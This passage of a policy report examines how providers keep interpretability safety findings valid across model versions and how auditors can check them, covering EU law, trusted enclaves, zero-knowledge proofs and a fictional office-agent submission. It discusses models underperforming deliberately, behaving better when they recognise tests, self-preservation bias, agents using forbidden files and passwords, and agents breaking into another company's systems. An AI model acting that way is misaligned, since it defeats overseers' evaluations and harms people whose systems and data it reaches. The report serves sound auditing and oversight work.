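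| Removing the direction for ethnic origin changes scores by less than 1% | Withdrawn | The provider can't repeat the test |

The provider cannot retest the last claim, because Article 4a required it to delete its data on ethnic origin. The manifest may still contain the dataset's hash, but testing the probe requires the data itself. The provider can collect new data if the conditions of Article 4a are met again, but until then it has no evidence for this claim about version 3.3.

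The re-runs give mixed results (the figures, like all the tool's figures, are invented). Removing the old direction for sex changes scores by 0.8%, which seems to confirm the claim. But with a newly trained probe the change is 2.6%, so the provider withdraws the claim. The nine heads still reproduce 83% of the parental leave penalty on retail applications, so that claim passes. On nursing applications they reproduce only 55%, so the provider has to limit the claim to retail jobs or look for another circuit.

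A claim withdrawn for version 3.3 may still be true of version 3.2. An applicant rejected by version 3.2 may complain months later, so the provider should keep the old package intact and file the new one alongside it.

### Safety arguments that update with the system

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for automating part of the work of keeping a safety case up to date. The method links claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with set limits, and flags a claim for review when a measurement falls outside its limit.

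For the chatbot, one indicator could be how well the "this is a test" direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones. If its AUC fell below 0.90, the software would flag the claim about unrecognised tests and every claim that depends on it. A person would still have to decide whether the argument could be repaired.

A provider that uses automatic checks will be tempted to keep training until a version passes, just as it might repeat its analyses until one is reassuring. The record should therefore include the versions that failed.

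### When the law requires an update

Under the EU AI Act, what a provider must do about a change depends on who assessed the system. The stadium's face-recognition system has a certificate from a notified body. Point 4.7 of the European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the provider to tell that body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Point 3.4 requires similar notice of changes to the quality management system, and point 5.3 lets the body run additional tests during its periodic audits.

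The provider of the recruitment tool has no notified body to inform. Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance, or one that alters its intended purpose. The provider assesses its own product, so it also decides whether a change is a substantial modification. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the July 2026 amendments, Article 43(3) does not list point 4.7 among the provisions that apply to medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I. Product-specific law governs changes to them.

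An employer that substantially modifies the tool, for example by fine-tuning it on its own hiring decisions, can become the provider of the modified version. The amended Article 25(2) then requires the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give targeted technical access for testing. The employer could use these to repeat the interpretability tests, but it couldn't rely on the original findings without checking that they still hold.

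Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after its release are not substantial modifications, and so don't require a new assessment, if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This provision covers only systems that keep learning, but the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment. A provider that fine-tunes its tool every few months can therefore argue that its planned updates don't require a new assessment either.

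The Code has stricter rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Further training, new tools, changed uses and serious incidents can be grounds. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the signatory must finish the update and the underlying risk assessment before releasing the change. It can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and the dependency graph would help it justify which parts it reuses.

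Scientific progress can also be grounds for updating the report, even if the model hasn't changed. The measure mentions developments that undermine the external validity of evaluations or materially improve evaluation methods. If a new study showed that the chatbot's steering method gives misleading results, the chatbot's developer might have to revise the report.

Providers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. Each update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why, with a version number and date. Under Measure 7.7, providers must give the AI Office access to an update within five business days of approving it. They may delay the full version by up to 15 business days if the Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim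 report without delay.

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep documentation, including a detailed description of the model's evaluations and their results, for at least ten years after the model's release. It doesn't mention the weights, probes or autoencoders. A provider could therefore comply and still be unable to repeat an experiment in year eight, because it had deleted the model or no longer had software that could run it.

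### The American approach to planned changes

US law has a more developed procedure for planned changes to medical devices. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its device submission, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, a plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It also includes acceptance criteria for the tests, and the manufacturer can't make a change under the plan if the change fails them.

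The EU's rule on planned changes has a similar purpose, but Annex IV is much less specific about what the plan must contain. It requires a description of the changes and of the technical solutions that keep the system compliant. The recruitment tool's provider also approves its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it.

A provider could still borrow the American structure for its findings. The plan for the nine heads might allow fine-tuning with the same training method on up to 50,000 new applications, and require the provider to repeat the patching test on 1,000 held-out applications. If the heads reproduced less than 80% of the penalty, the provider would withdraw the claim before releasing the fine-tuned model.

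### When a finding can carry over without a repeat

A provider does not need to repeat any tests if nothing the finding depends on has changed. This is the case, for example, if the provider has only redesigned the recruiter's screen and the weights, tokenizer, prompts and settings all have the same hashes as before.

When the weights have changed, the provider needs evidence that changes of this kind leave the finding intact. Very similar activations before and after the change would be a good sign. Tsatsos found that activations in some versions of his base models trained by reinforcement learning alone had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the originals (1 means the same direction). But autoencoder features can change considerably even when the raw activations hardly change, so the provider should measure similarity in the features or directions that the finding uses.

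A quick check can replace the full analysis if the provider sets a limit in advance on acceptable change and the whole uncertainty interval falls within it. In one of Tsatsos's model families, the AUC fell by 0.011 after distillation, but the uncertainty interval extended to a fall of 0.034. That result would pass with a limit of 0.05 but fail with 0.02. Tsatsos notes that his results show similar accuracy but don't establish equivalence, and that his intervals are too narrow.

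The provider also needs a record of cases in which it ran both the quick check and the full analysis. Suppose the check passed for 20 past updates and the full analysis confirmed the finding every time. The failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

at 95% confidence. Getting that bound below 5% would take 59 updates without a failure, which is more than most products will ever have. Several providers could reach that number together by pooling their records, if they used the same methods and made similar updates. A provider that switches from imitation to training on safety reasoning can't rely on such a record, because Nguyen and colleagues found that this switch changes how a model refuses.

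## Whether an outsider can check the package

The recruitment tool's provider has updated its findings for version 3.3 and signed a new manifest, but so far only its own staff have tested any of them. An outside auditor can check the package at four levels of depth, each of which can catch mistakes the earlier ones miss. The times below are rough guesses for a package with a few findings.

| Depth | Access | Skill | Time | Mistakes it can catch |
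|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Documents | Statistics, basic interpretability | Days to months | Overstated claims, missing baselines, gaps in the argument |
| Re-run the provider's code on the files listed in the manifest | Code, data, probe, and a way to run the model | Machine-learning engineering | Days to weeks | Wrong figures, undocumented steps, results from another version |
| Repeat the analysis with the auditor's own prompts and settings | Reading and changing activations | Interpretability research | Weeks | Results that depend on the provider's choices |
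| Test the auditor's method on models with planted behaviour | Models that the auditor can train | Interpretability and model training | Weeks to months | Methods that miss what they are meant to find |

A package might include the claim that removing the direction for sex changes scores by less than 1% on 2,000 applications. A reader may notice that the package has no comparison with random directions. An auditor who re-runs the code may find that it skips long applications and scores only 1,700. If she trains her own probe on applications from another employer, she may find that removing its direction changes scores by 3%.

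An auditor who finds nothing wrong still has to know how often her method misses a problem. She could train 20 copies of a similar model to rely on sex and 20 not to, and have a colleague apply the method without knowing which are which. Suppose it flags 18 of the first group and 2 of the second. At those rates, the method gives a clean result for 10% of models that rely on sex and 90% of those that don't, so a clean result divides the odds of a problem by nine. If she had put the probability of a problem at 20%, a clean result would lower it to 2.7%. If the method had flagged only 8 of the first group, a clean result would lower it only to about 14%. She should train the behaviour in using several methods, because the AuditBench results depended heavily on how the researchers had done this.

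### What a review of the documents found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an outsider can check mainly by reading documents. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or four person-months in total. They used the published safety case, the company's safety framework and the model card. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

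The safety case has two main steps. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. The second is that Gemini did too badly on tests of these abilities to have both.

The reviewers challenged the first step with accidents that required no stealth at all. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code. In both cases, somebody had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed. (Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves set as the threshold for severe economic harm, so CrowdStrike is the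 stronger example.)

On the second step, they judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on the tasks in question, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in use. They also found no proof that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed.

The reviewers also couldn't tell from the documents whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini, whether it covered the model alone or also its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has 185,000 employees. They didn't have a hazard analysis either, if one existed.

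Many of the weaknesses were apparent on a first reading, especially to the more experienced reviewers. An assessor can therefore learn a lot by reading the file for a few days before paying for a more thorough check. But reading can't show whether a test score is correct or whether a model deliberately underperformed. The reviewers point out that the tests observed behaviour, while the safety claim was about abilities inside the model. An interpretability finding might have helped by providing evidence about those abilities, but reviewers with the same access could not have checked it.

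### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reported that the known voluntary audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access, which lets auditors send inputs and see outputs but nothing else. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and lets auditors fine-tune the model. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code and the developer's internal test results.

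Auditors who see only a model's outputs arguably can't understand it, because it has far too many possible inputs and they must guess which ones matter. They also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter, and a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers without correcting the underlying fault. Nor can these auditors check interpretability findings, because the experiments work on activations.

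*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of AI auditing, treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because it yields direct evidence of how the system would behave in practice, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position. An equality body should still begin by counting invitations, and an auditor needs white-box access only when the provider relies on a claim about the model's internals.

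How much the extra access helps depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained simulated auditors with different amounts of access, data and computing power. For estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups, data and computing power mattered more than access to internals. Access was decisive for detecting manipulation, in which a developer replaced the model's response with its response to a different input. For detecting lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to more didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. Most of the models in the first two tasks were tiny, and a better method might get more out of the same access. Still, the results suggest that a provider unwilling to reveal activations could compensate by allowing more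 queries in a fairness audit, but not in an audit for manipulation.

Goyal and colleagues also note that in the hidden-objective experiment by Marks and colleagues, the team that failed had only API access. The successful teams had training data as well as weights, so access to the model's internals alone may not explain why they succeeded.

By 2026, developers sometimes granted deeper access, but on terms they negotiated individually. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, for example, covers the internals of its models. But after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, they were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from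 their report. Investigators with this level of access can read records, but they can't repeat an interpretability experiment on the main model.

### Checking a model without taking a copy

Providers have good reason to protect their weights, because a thief could run the model or remove its safeguards. An auditor can work around this restriction in several ways.

The simplest way for an outsider to check the package is to go to the provider. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare this with the "clean rooms" that companies use before a merger, where a few people see confidential files under strict rules. Auditors might work on monitored computers and sign agreements that make them liable for leaks. But the provider may watch the auditor's tests and learn what she is looking for, or train the next version to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore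 want test environments in which the provider cannot observe or influence the tests.

Another option is a restricted research interface. The auditor sends instructions such as "replace the output of head 7 in layer 12 with its value on this other application", and the provider's servers return the scores. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if she can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. It suits the third depth well because she can choose the prompts, layers and baselines herself. But she has to trust that the servers ran her instructions on the model in the manifest. Even without a copy of the weights, she might also be able to reconstruct confidential information from many answers.

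Trusted hardware addresses the problem of trust with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it loaded, a process called remote attestation. Zero-knowledge proofs go further by relying on mathematics rather than trust in a chip. They let a provider prove that it ran a stated computation on a particular set of weights without revealing them.

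### One attested run, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system in which neither the provider nor the auditor has to show the other its secrets. They tested it on ordinary benchmarks, but the same steps could serve for the recruitment tool's finding about sex:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the data. Here these would include 2,000 applications and the probe.
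2. An enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement that links the public key to that image.
3. The provider and the auditor each check the signature and compare the image with the published one.
4. The provider encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them and uploads them. The auditor does the same with her code and data.
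5. The enclave decrypts everything, calculates a hash of each part, and runs the test in a sandbox so that faulty or malicious code can't tamper with the record.
6. It releases one overall result, for example "average change in score: 0.8%". The chip signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, code and data, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
7. When someone later uses the tool, a second enclave refuses to run unless the model's hash matches the one in the log. The user can get a signed statement linking the answer to the audited model.

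The last step establishes which model customers are using, which the manifest can't do. The sixth step protects the provider's secrets by releasing only a single overall figure. This is a drawback for interpretability, because an auditor can't inspect individual activations to find out why the result looks odd. She would have to agree on further outputs in advance.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on ordinary processors because its enclaves had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU outside an enclave, and was about 110 times slower. At those rates, 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 45 hours and cost $17, compared with 25 minutes and $0.36 on the GPU. The prototype also scored lower on tests, such as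 51.4% instead of 58.9% on one of general knowledge, probably in part because of the compression.

Newer hardware has removed much of this overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs add less than 7% overhead when running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none with a 70-billion-parameter one. The largest models need several GPUs at once, and in April *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation. But in August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts the links between GPUs and lets an outsider verify the whole system.

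The remaining obstacles are mostly practical. Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined that used NVIDIA enclaves to protect both sides during evaluations. The trial covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

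### What zero-knowledge proofs can do so far

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) designed *ExpProof* to address a problem described by Bordt and colleagues, in which a bank can pick whichever explanation of a refused loan suits it. The bank publishes a commitment, a string that fixes its model's weights without revealing them. For each customer, it then proves that it used those weights and followed an agreed explanation method. That method, a version of LIME, slightly varies the customer's details many times and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. Because the customer supplies part of the random number that determines the variations, the bank can't choose them to its advantage.

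Producing a proof for standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about an eighth of a second. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units each.

Others have since proved the outputs of much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests in which an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves every step of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token.

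| System | Largest model | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof | Two layers of 16 units | Up to about 1.5 minutes per standard explanation | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters in this test | 388 seconds per run | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, as Solberg describes it | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | Yes |

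Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Testing 2,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, with and without the direction for sex, would involve 4 million tokens. At Sable's speed and price, proving these runs would take about 25 hours and cost roughly $62. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model completely. He recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

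These systems also prove the output of a slightly different model from the one people use. Normal language models round numbers in ways that vary with the hardware, so Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On one set of texts, the two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. A provider would have to show that its finding holds for the original model, as it would after any other change to the model.

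None of these systems proves a complete interpretability analysis. ExpProof comes closest, but it proves LIME explanations, which are computed from a model's inputs and outputs. Someone would still have to write the probe, the removal of a direction and the baseline as computations that the prover can handle.

### A valid proof of a wrong conclusion

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a particular program ran on a particular model and gave a particular result, but not that the program was a good test. A chip would have signed the misleading 0.8% that the old direction for sex gave on version 3.3, and an assessor who took the signature as confirmation that the tool ignores sex would have been wrong.

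Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can train a model to give innocent explanations for biased decisions. The proof will then show only that the model computed the explanation correctly. They suggest proving how the developer trained the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports progress on this for models with up to 13 billion parameters, where the proof itself took 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge. A challenge of that size covers far less than a full training run, and an assessor would still need to understand the training process well enough to recognise a suspicious step.

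These tools are most useful between the second and third depths. They can spare the auditor from having to trust that the provider ran the agreed test honestly, and they let her use prompts the provider has never seen. She still has to choose a sound test, try it on models with known behaviour and interpret the result.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how deeply the auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of whole companies. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

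| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, extensive documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
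| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; attested hardware, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them and would probably not notice that a provider had trained six probes and filed only the reassuring one. At AAL-2, they reproduce a sample of internal evaluations and look for cherry-picked results, so they might find the other five probes in the records. If the provider had deleted those records, auditors would probably need the continuous access of AAL-3 to find out. AAL-3 is also the first level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to do comprehensive interpretability research.

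They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most advanced AI companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was much shorter than the months AAL-2 requires, although it examined one incident and not the whole company. For the recruitment tool's provider, even AAL-1 might cost more than developing the product. A smaller company would need a narrower audit of one or two findings, or have to share the cost with others that build on the same model.

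### Who may audit

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, outside evaluators of the most capable models must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience of evaluating models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. These requirements don't mention interpretability. An evaluator with a strong record in testing chatbots for biological risks could qualify without having trained a probe, so a provider that relies on interpretability findings should show that at least one evaluator has interpretability skills.

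Auditors are harder to keep independent when the company they examine pays them. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an auditor with a fixed fee may hope for future work or fear losing access. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the company, audit firms not to depend on one client for their income, and people who move between an audit firm and a company it audits to wait before starting the new job. They also call for research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend directly on the company.

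Strict independence rules could leave too few auditors, because few people can audit the most advanced models and many of them hold shares in the companies that develop them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit. The problem is worse for interpretability, because much of the expertise in the largest models is inside the companies that own them. A former employee could, for example, set up the patching software, while an independent researcher chooses the prompts and writes the conclusion.

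Some lawmakers have begun to regulate audits and auditors. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, which would cover products like the recruitment tool. In California, an early version of a 2025 bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Another bill from that year, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency.

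In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force. Goyal and colleagues see a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger number of outside auditors who are more independent but have less access. An assessor could use both, with embedded evaluators running experiments that outsiders have designed.

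Audit reports should also disclose disagreements between the auditor and the provider. Suppose the auditor concludes that the nine attention heads explain the parental leave penalty only for retail jobs, while the provider attributes that limit to the nursing applications she chose. If they settle on a vague compromise ("the heads contribute to the penalty in many cases"), the assessor loses the most useful information in the report. The report should instead state both positions and name an experiment that could decide between them. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. If the provider has removed passages, the report should say how many and why, so the assessor can ask to see them.

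Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could add replications, criticisms and negative results to a study at any time. The platform would suit disputes about methods or public models. For confidential models, the AI Office or another authority would need a private equivalent. Otherwise, each auditor would have to rediscover the same problems.

### A trial of the auditors

A trial could test whether auditors agree with one another and whether they are right. The organisers would prepare 120 packages about models whose behaviour they had planted and confirmed. Half would make true claims backed by sound analyses. The other half would contain faults that assessors fear, such as mislabelled training data, a hand-picked probe, a finding from an earlier version of the model, or a direction that captures only part of a concept. Five teams with no stake in the results, working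 separately, would each judge every package "supported" or "not supported".

The even split matters. If 90% of the packages were sound and two teams approved 90% of them at random, they would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time without checking anything. With an even split and teams that approve half, chance agreement is 50%. If two teams then agreed on 108 of the 120 packages, or 90%, their agreement corrected for chance would be

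κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

The teams could still all miss the same faults, so the organisers would also count how many of the 60 faulty packages each team approved. A team that approved none could claim, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5% of faults like these.

The organisers should also vary the depth of checking. Each team would read some packages without running anything, re-run the code for others, and repeat the analysis for the rest, with the packages assigned at random. If reading alone caught nearly as many faults as repeating the analysis, regulators could save most of the cost of checking and providers would not have to share their weights. If auditors caught the hand-picked probes and partial directions only when they could change the model's activations, a national authority without access to the weights would have little reason to rely on such findings.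 Some packages should come from real submissions in which someone later found a mistake, because faults that organisers invent may be easier to spot than the ones providers make.

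## A worked example of a submission and its examination

Everything about the following submission is fictional, including the provider, the model and all the figures.

The provider sells a general-purpose model that works as an office agent, reading files and sending e-mails for its users. The provider tested the model on 2,000 tasks, each with an easy way to break the instructions, and the model used a forbidden file or password in 8 of them. The provider wants to cite this 0.4% misconduct rate in its Model Report as evidence that the risk of losing control of the model is acceptable.

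A model may behave better when it recognises a test. The provider therefore trained a probe to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, suppressed the direction the probe had found, and ran the 2,000 tasks again. This time the model misbehaved in 10 runs. The draft report concludes that "the model's low rate of misconduct in tests is not explained by its recognising the tests."

Real experiments make that conclusion plausible but far from certain. In the closest one, from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test awareness didn't make either of two models favour its own preservation more often. The researchers couldn't steer two other models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, for which the result mattered most because it showed the most test awareness in the sample (42.6%) and a low rate of self-preservation (12.7%). By contrast, the suppression test discussed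 in *Claude Opus 4.6* found a modest increase in some kinds of misaligned behaviour.

### Narrowing the claim

The misconduct rate rose from 0.4% to 0.5%, a difference of 0.1 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval, in percentage points, is

0.1 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 99.6/2,000 + 0.5 × 99.5/2,000) ≈ 0.1 ± 0.4

or −0.3 to +0.5. The data therefore don't exclude a rise of half a point, which would take the rate from 0.4% to 0.9% and more than double it.

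The draft treats the lack of a clear difference as proof that there is no difference. But misconduct is so rare that an experiment of this size would miss a true doubling of the rate about six times in ten. If the two rates stayed at 0.4% and 0.5%, the provider would need about 34,000 runs in each condition to bring the upper end of the interval down to 0.2 percentage points. The provider decides not to pay for these runs and narrows the claim instead.

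### The claim record

The provider fills in one record for the finding:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Suppressing the model's internal signal of test recognition changed the misconduct rate from 0.4% (8 of 2,000 runs) to 0.5% (10 of 2,000). The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 0.5, which would more than double the rate. |
| Scope | Office tasks in English, on the provider's own test prompts. Misconduct means using a file or password that the instructions forbid. |
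| Model identifier | Version 4.1, with the hashes listed in the manifest |
| Analyses | Probe for test prompts (AUC 0.96 on held-out prompts); 2,000 normal runs; 2,000 runs with the probe's direction suppressed |
| Controls | Suppressing random directions of equal size gave similar misconduct rates. Scores on ordinary tasks did not fall. |
| Agreement across settings | 21 of 24 settings, a modal share of 0.875. The settings combine three layers, four strengths of suppression and two ways of finding the direction. All three exceptions use the greatest strength. |
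| Dependencies | Weights of version 4.1; prompts and their labels; the probe; the software that detects misconduct |
| Known limits | No measure of how completely suppression removes test recognition; no data from real use |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The probe's AUC falls below 0.90 on new prompts; a repeat finds a clear rise in misconduct; the weights change and the provider has not repeated the analyses |
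| Legal provision | Code of Practice, Measure 7.2 (reasons for accepting the risk) and Appendix 3.2 (minimising deception by the model during evaluations) |

Appendix 3.2 applies because the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, defines deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and then underperforming or otherwise undermining oversight. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of such deception.

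Besides the random samples, Measure 7.3 of the Code requires the provider to file any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a systemic risk, and all 18 cases of misconduct arguably do.

A modal share of 0.875 satisfies Mahale's filing rule at a tolerance of 0.20 but not at 0.10. The provider also counted a setting as agreeing if it showed no statistically clear rise, so a setting with 17 cases would have counted even though that is more than double the 8 in the normal runs. This criterion suits the draft claim better than the narrowed one.

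All three exceptions are among the six settings, out of 24, that use the greatest strength, so half of the strongest tests contradict the conclusion. Stronger suppression may have removed more of the model's test recognition and exposed misconduct, or it may have just damaged the model. An examiner can't tell which by counting settings.

The control with random directions is also weak here, because suppression changed almost nothing. We would expect random directions to give a similar result if test recognition didn't matter, but also if the provider had suppressed the wrong direction.

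The submission lacks a positive control, a case where the method should find an effect. The provider could train a copy of the model to misbehave only when it doesn't recognise a test, and check that suppression makes the copy misbehave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Hua and others, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then changed its activations to make it behave as it did with real users.

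### What the assessor finds

An evaluator at the AI Office re-runs the provider's code and gets 8 and 10 cases of misconduct, as reported. Because the code fixes the random seeds, this confirms that the files and figures match, but not that 2,000 fresh runs would give the same result.

She then writes her own prompts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, collects transcripts from real use to compare with its tests. This helps separate recognition caused by the task from recognition caused by an artificial environment. The first kind may be unavoidable, since some high-stakes tasks hardly ever occur in ordinary use. The evaluator likewise mixes tasks from real use with tests that resemble them.

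On her prompts, the probe's AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.71. This drop meets the first condition for withdrawal in the provider's record and weakens the evidence that the suppressed signal was test recognition.

The probe may have learned to recognise the layout of test prompts. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found this fault in probes on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. She trained them in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, and then rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark items, for example with four answer options. Her probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. After she trained it on benchmark questions and ordinary requests in both layouts, the figure fell to 7.2%.

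The provider could try the same repair, but would have to test it on prompts from new sources. Devbunova's improved probe was tested on held-out prompts from the same four collections it was trained on, so it may have partly learned to recognise the collections. Neither version of the probe labelled any prompt from two sets of harmful requests as an evaluation, although researchers use both sets for safety tests.

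Another explanation is that the evaluator's tests are more realistic and the model itself often fails to recognise them. The AUC measures how well the probe predicts her labels, and she has labelled what each prompt is, not what the model takes it for. To investigate, she trains a new probe on half of her prompts and tests it on the other half. If the new probe also stays near 0.71, the model may not distinguish these prompts well. If it reaches 0.96, the provider's probe missed most of the available signal. Under the bell-curve model for rotated probes, the old direction would capture only

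Φ⁻¹(0.71) / Φ⁻¹(0.96) ≈ 0.55/1.75 ≈ 32%

of the separation between tests and ordinary prompts. Suppressing it would leave about 95% of the signal in place.

However, a direction that detects tests poorly can still be useful for suppressing test recognition. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to add a marker symbol to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test. The marker labelled each answer independently of the model's written reasoning. The best of ten probes predicted the marker with a median AUC of only 0.661 across four sets of prompts. One of the other directions did no better than chance at the same point in the text, but steering with it changed how often the marker appeared.

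Steering away from test recognition had a very uneven effect. It cut the marker rate from 5.0% to 0.2% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on the exam questions of MMLU. So neither the 0.71 nor the 0.96 establishes whether the provider's suppression worked.

The evaluator can calculate how much incomplete suppression matters. Let s be the share of recognised tests in which suppression actually removes the recognition, and D the measured rise in misconduct. If suppression has no other effect and the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, then

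rate in ordinary use = rate in tests + D/s

If D is 0.5 points, the top of its interval, the rate in ordinary use could be 0.9% with complete suppression (s = 1), 1.4% if suppression worked half the time (s = 0.5), and almost 6% if s were 0.09, matching the 9% relative fall in the marker rate on MMLU. The provider's record contains no estimate of s.

Meanwhile, the provider fine-tunes the model on spreadsheet tasks and calls the new model version 4.2. The manifest lists two results that must be repeated, the probe's AUC and the misconduct comparison with its 24 settings. The prompt labels remain valid. The finding applies only to version 4.1 until the provider has repeated both analyses.

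Findings from a different version of a model also appear in real documents. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic discloses that it took the activations for its white-box analysis from an earlier training snapshot, not the released model. An assessor could use that analysis to decide what to look for in the released model, but would need new activations from that model to confirm the findings.

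### The revised claim and the questions sent back

The evaluator asks the provider to withdraw the phrase "internal signal of test recognition" and proposes this wording:

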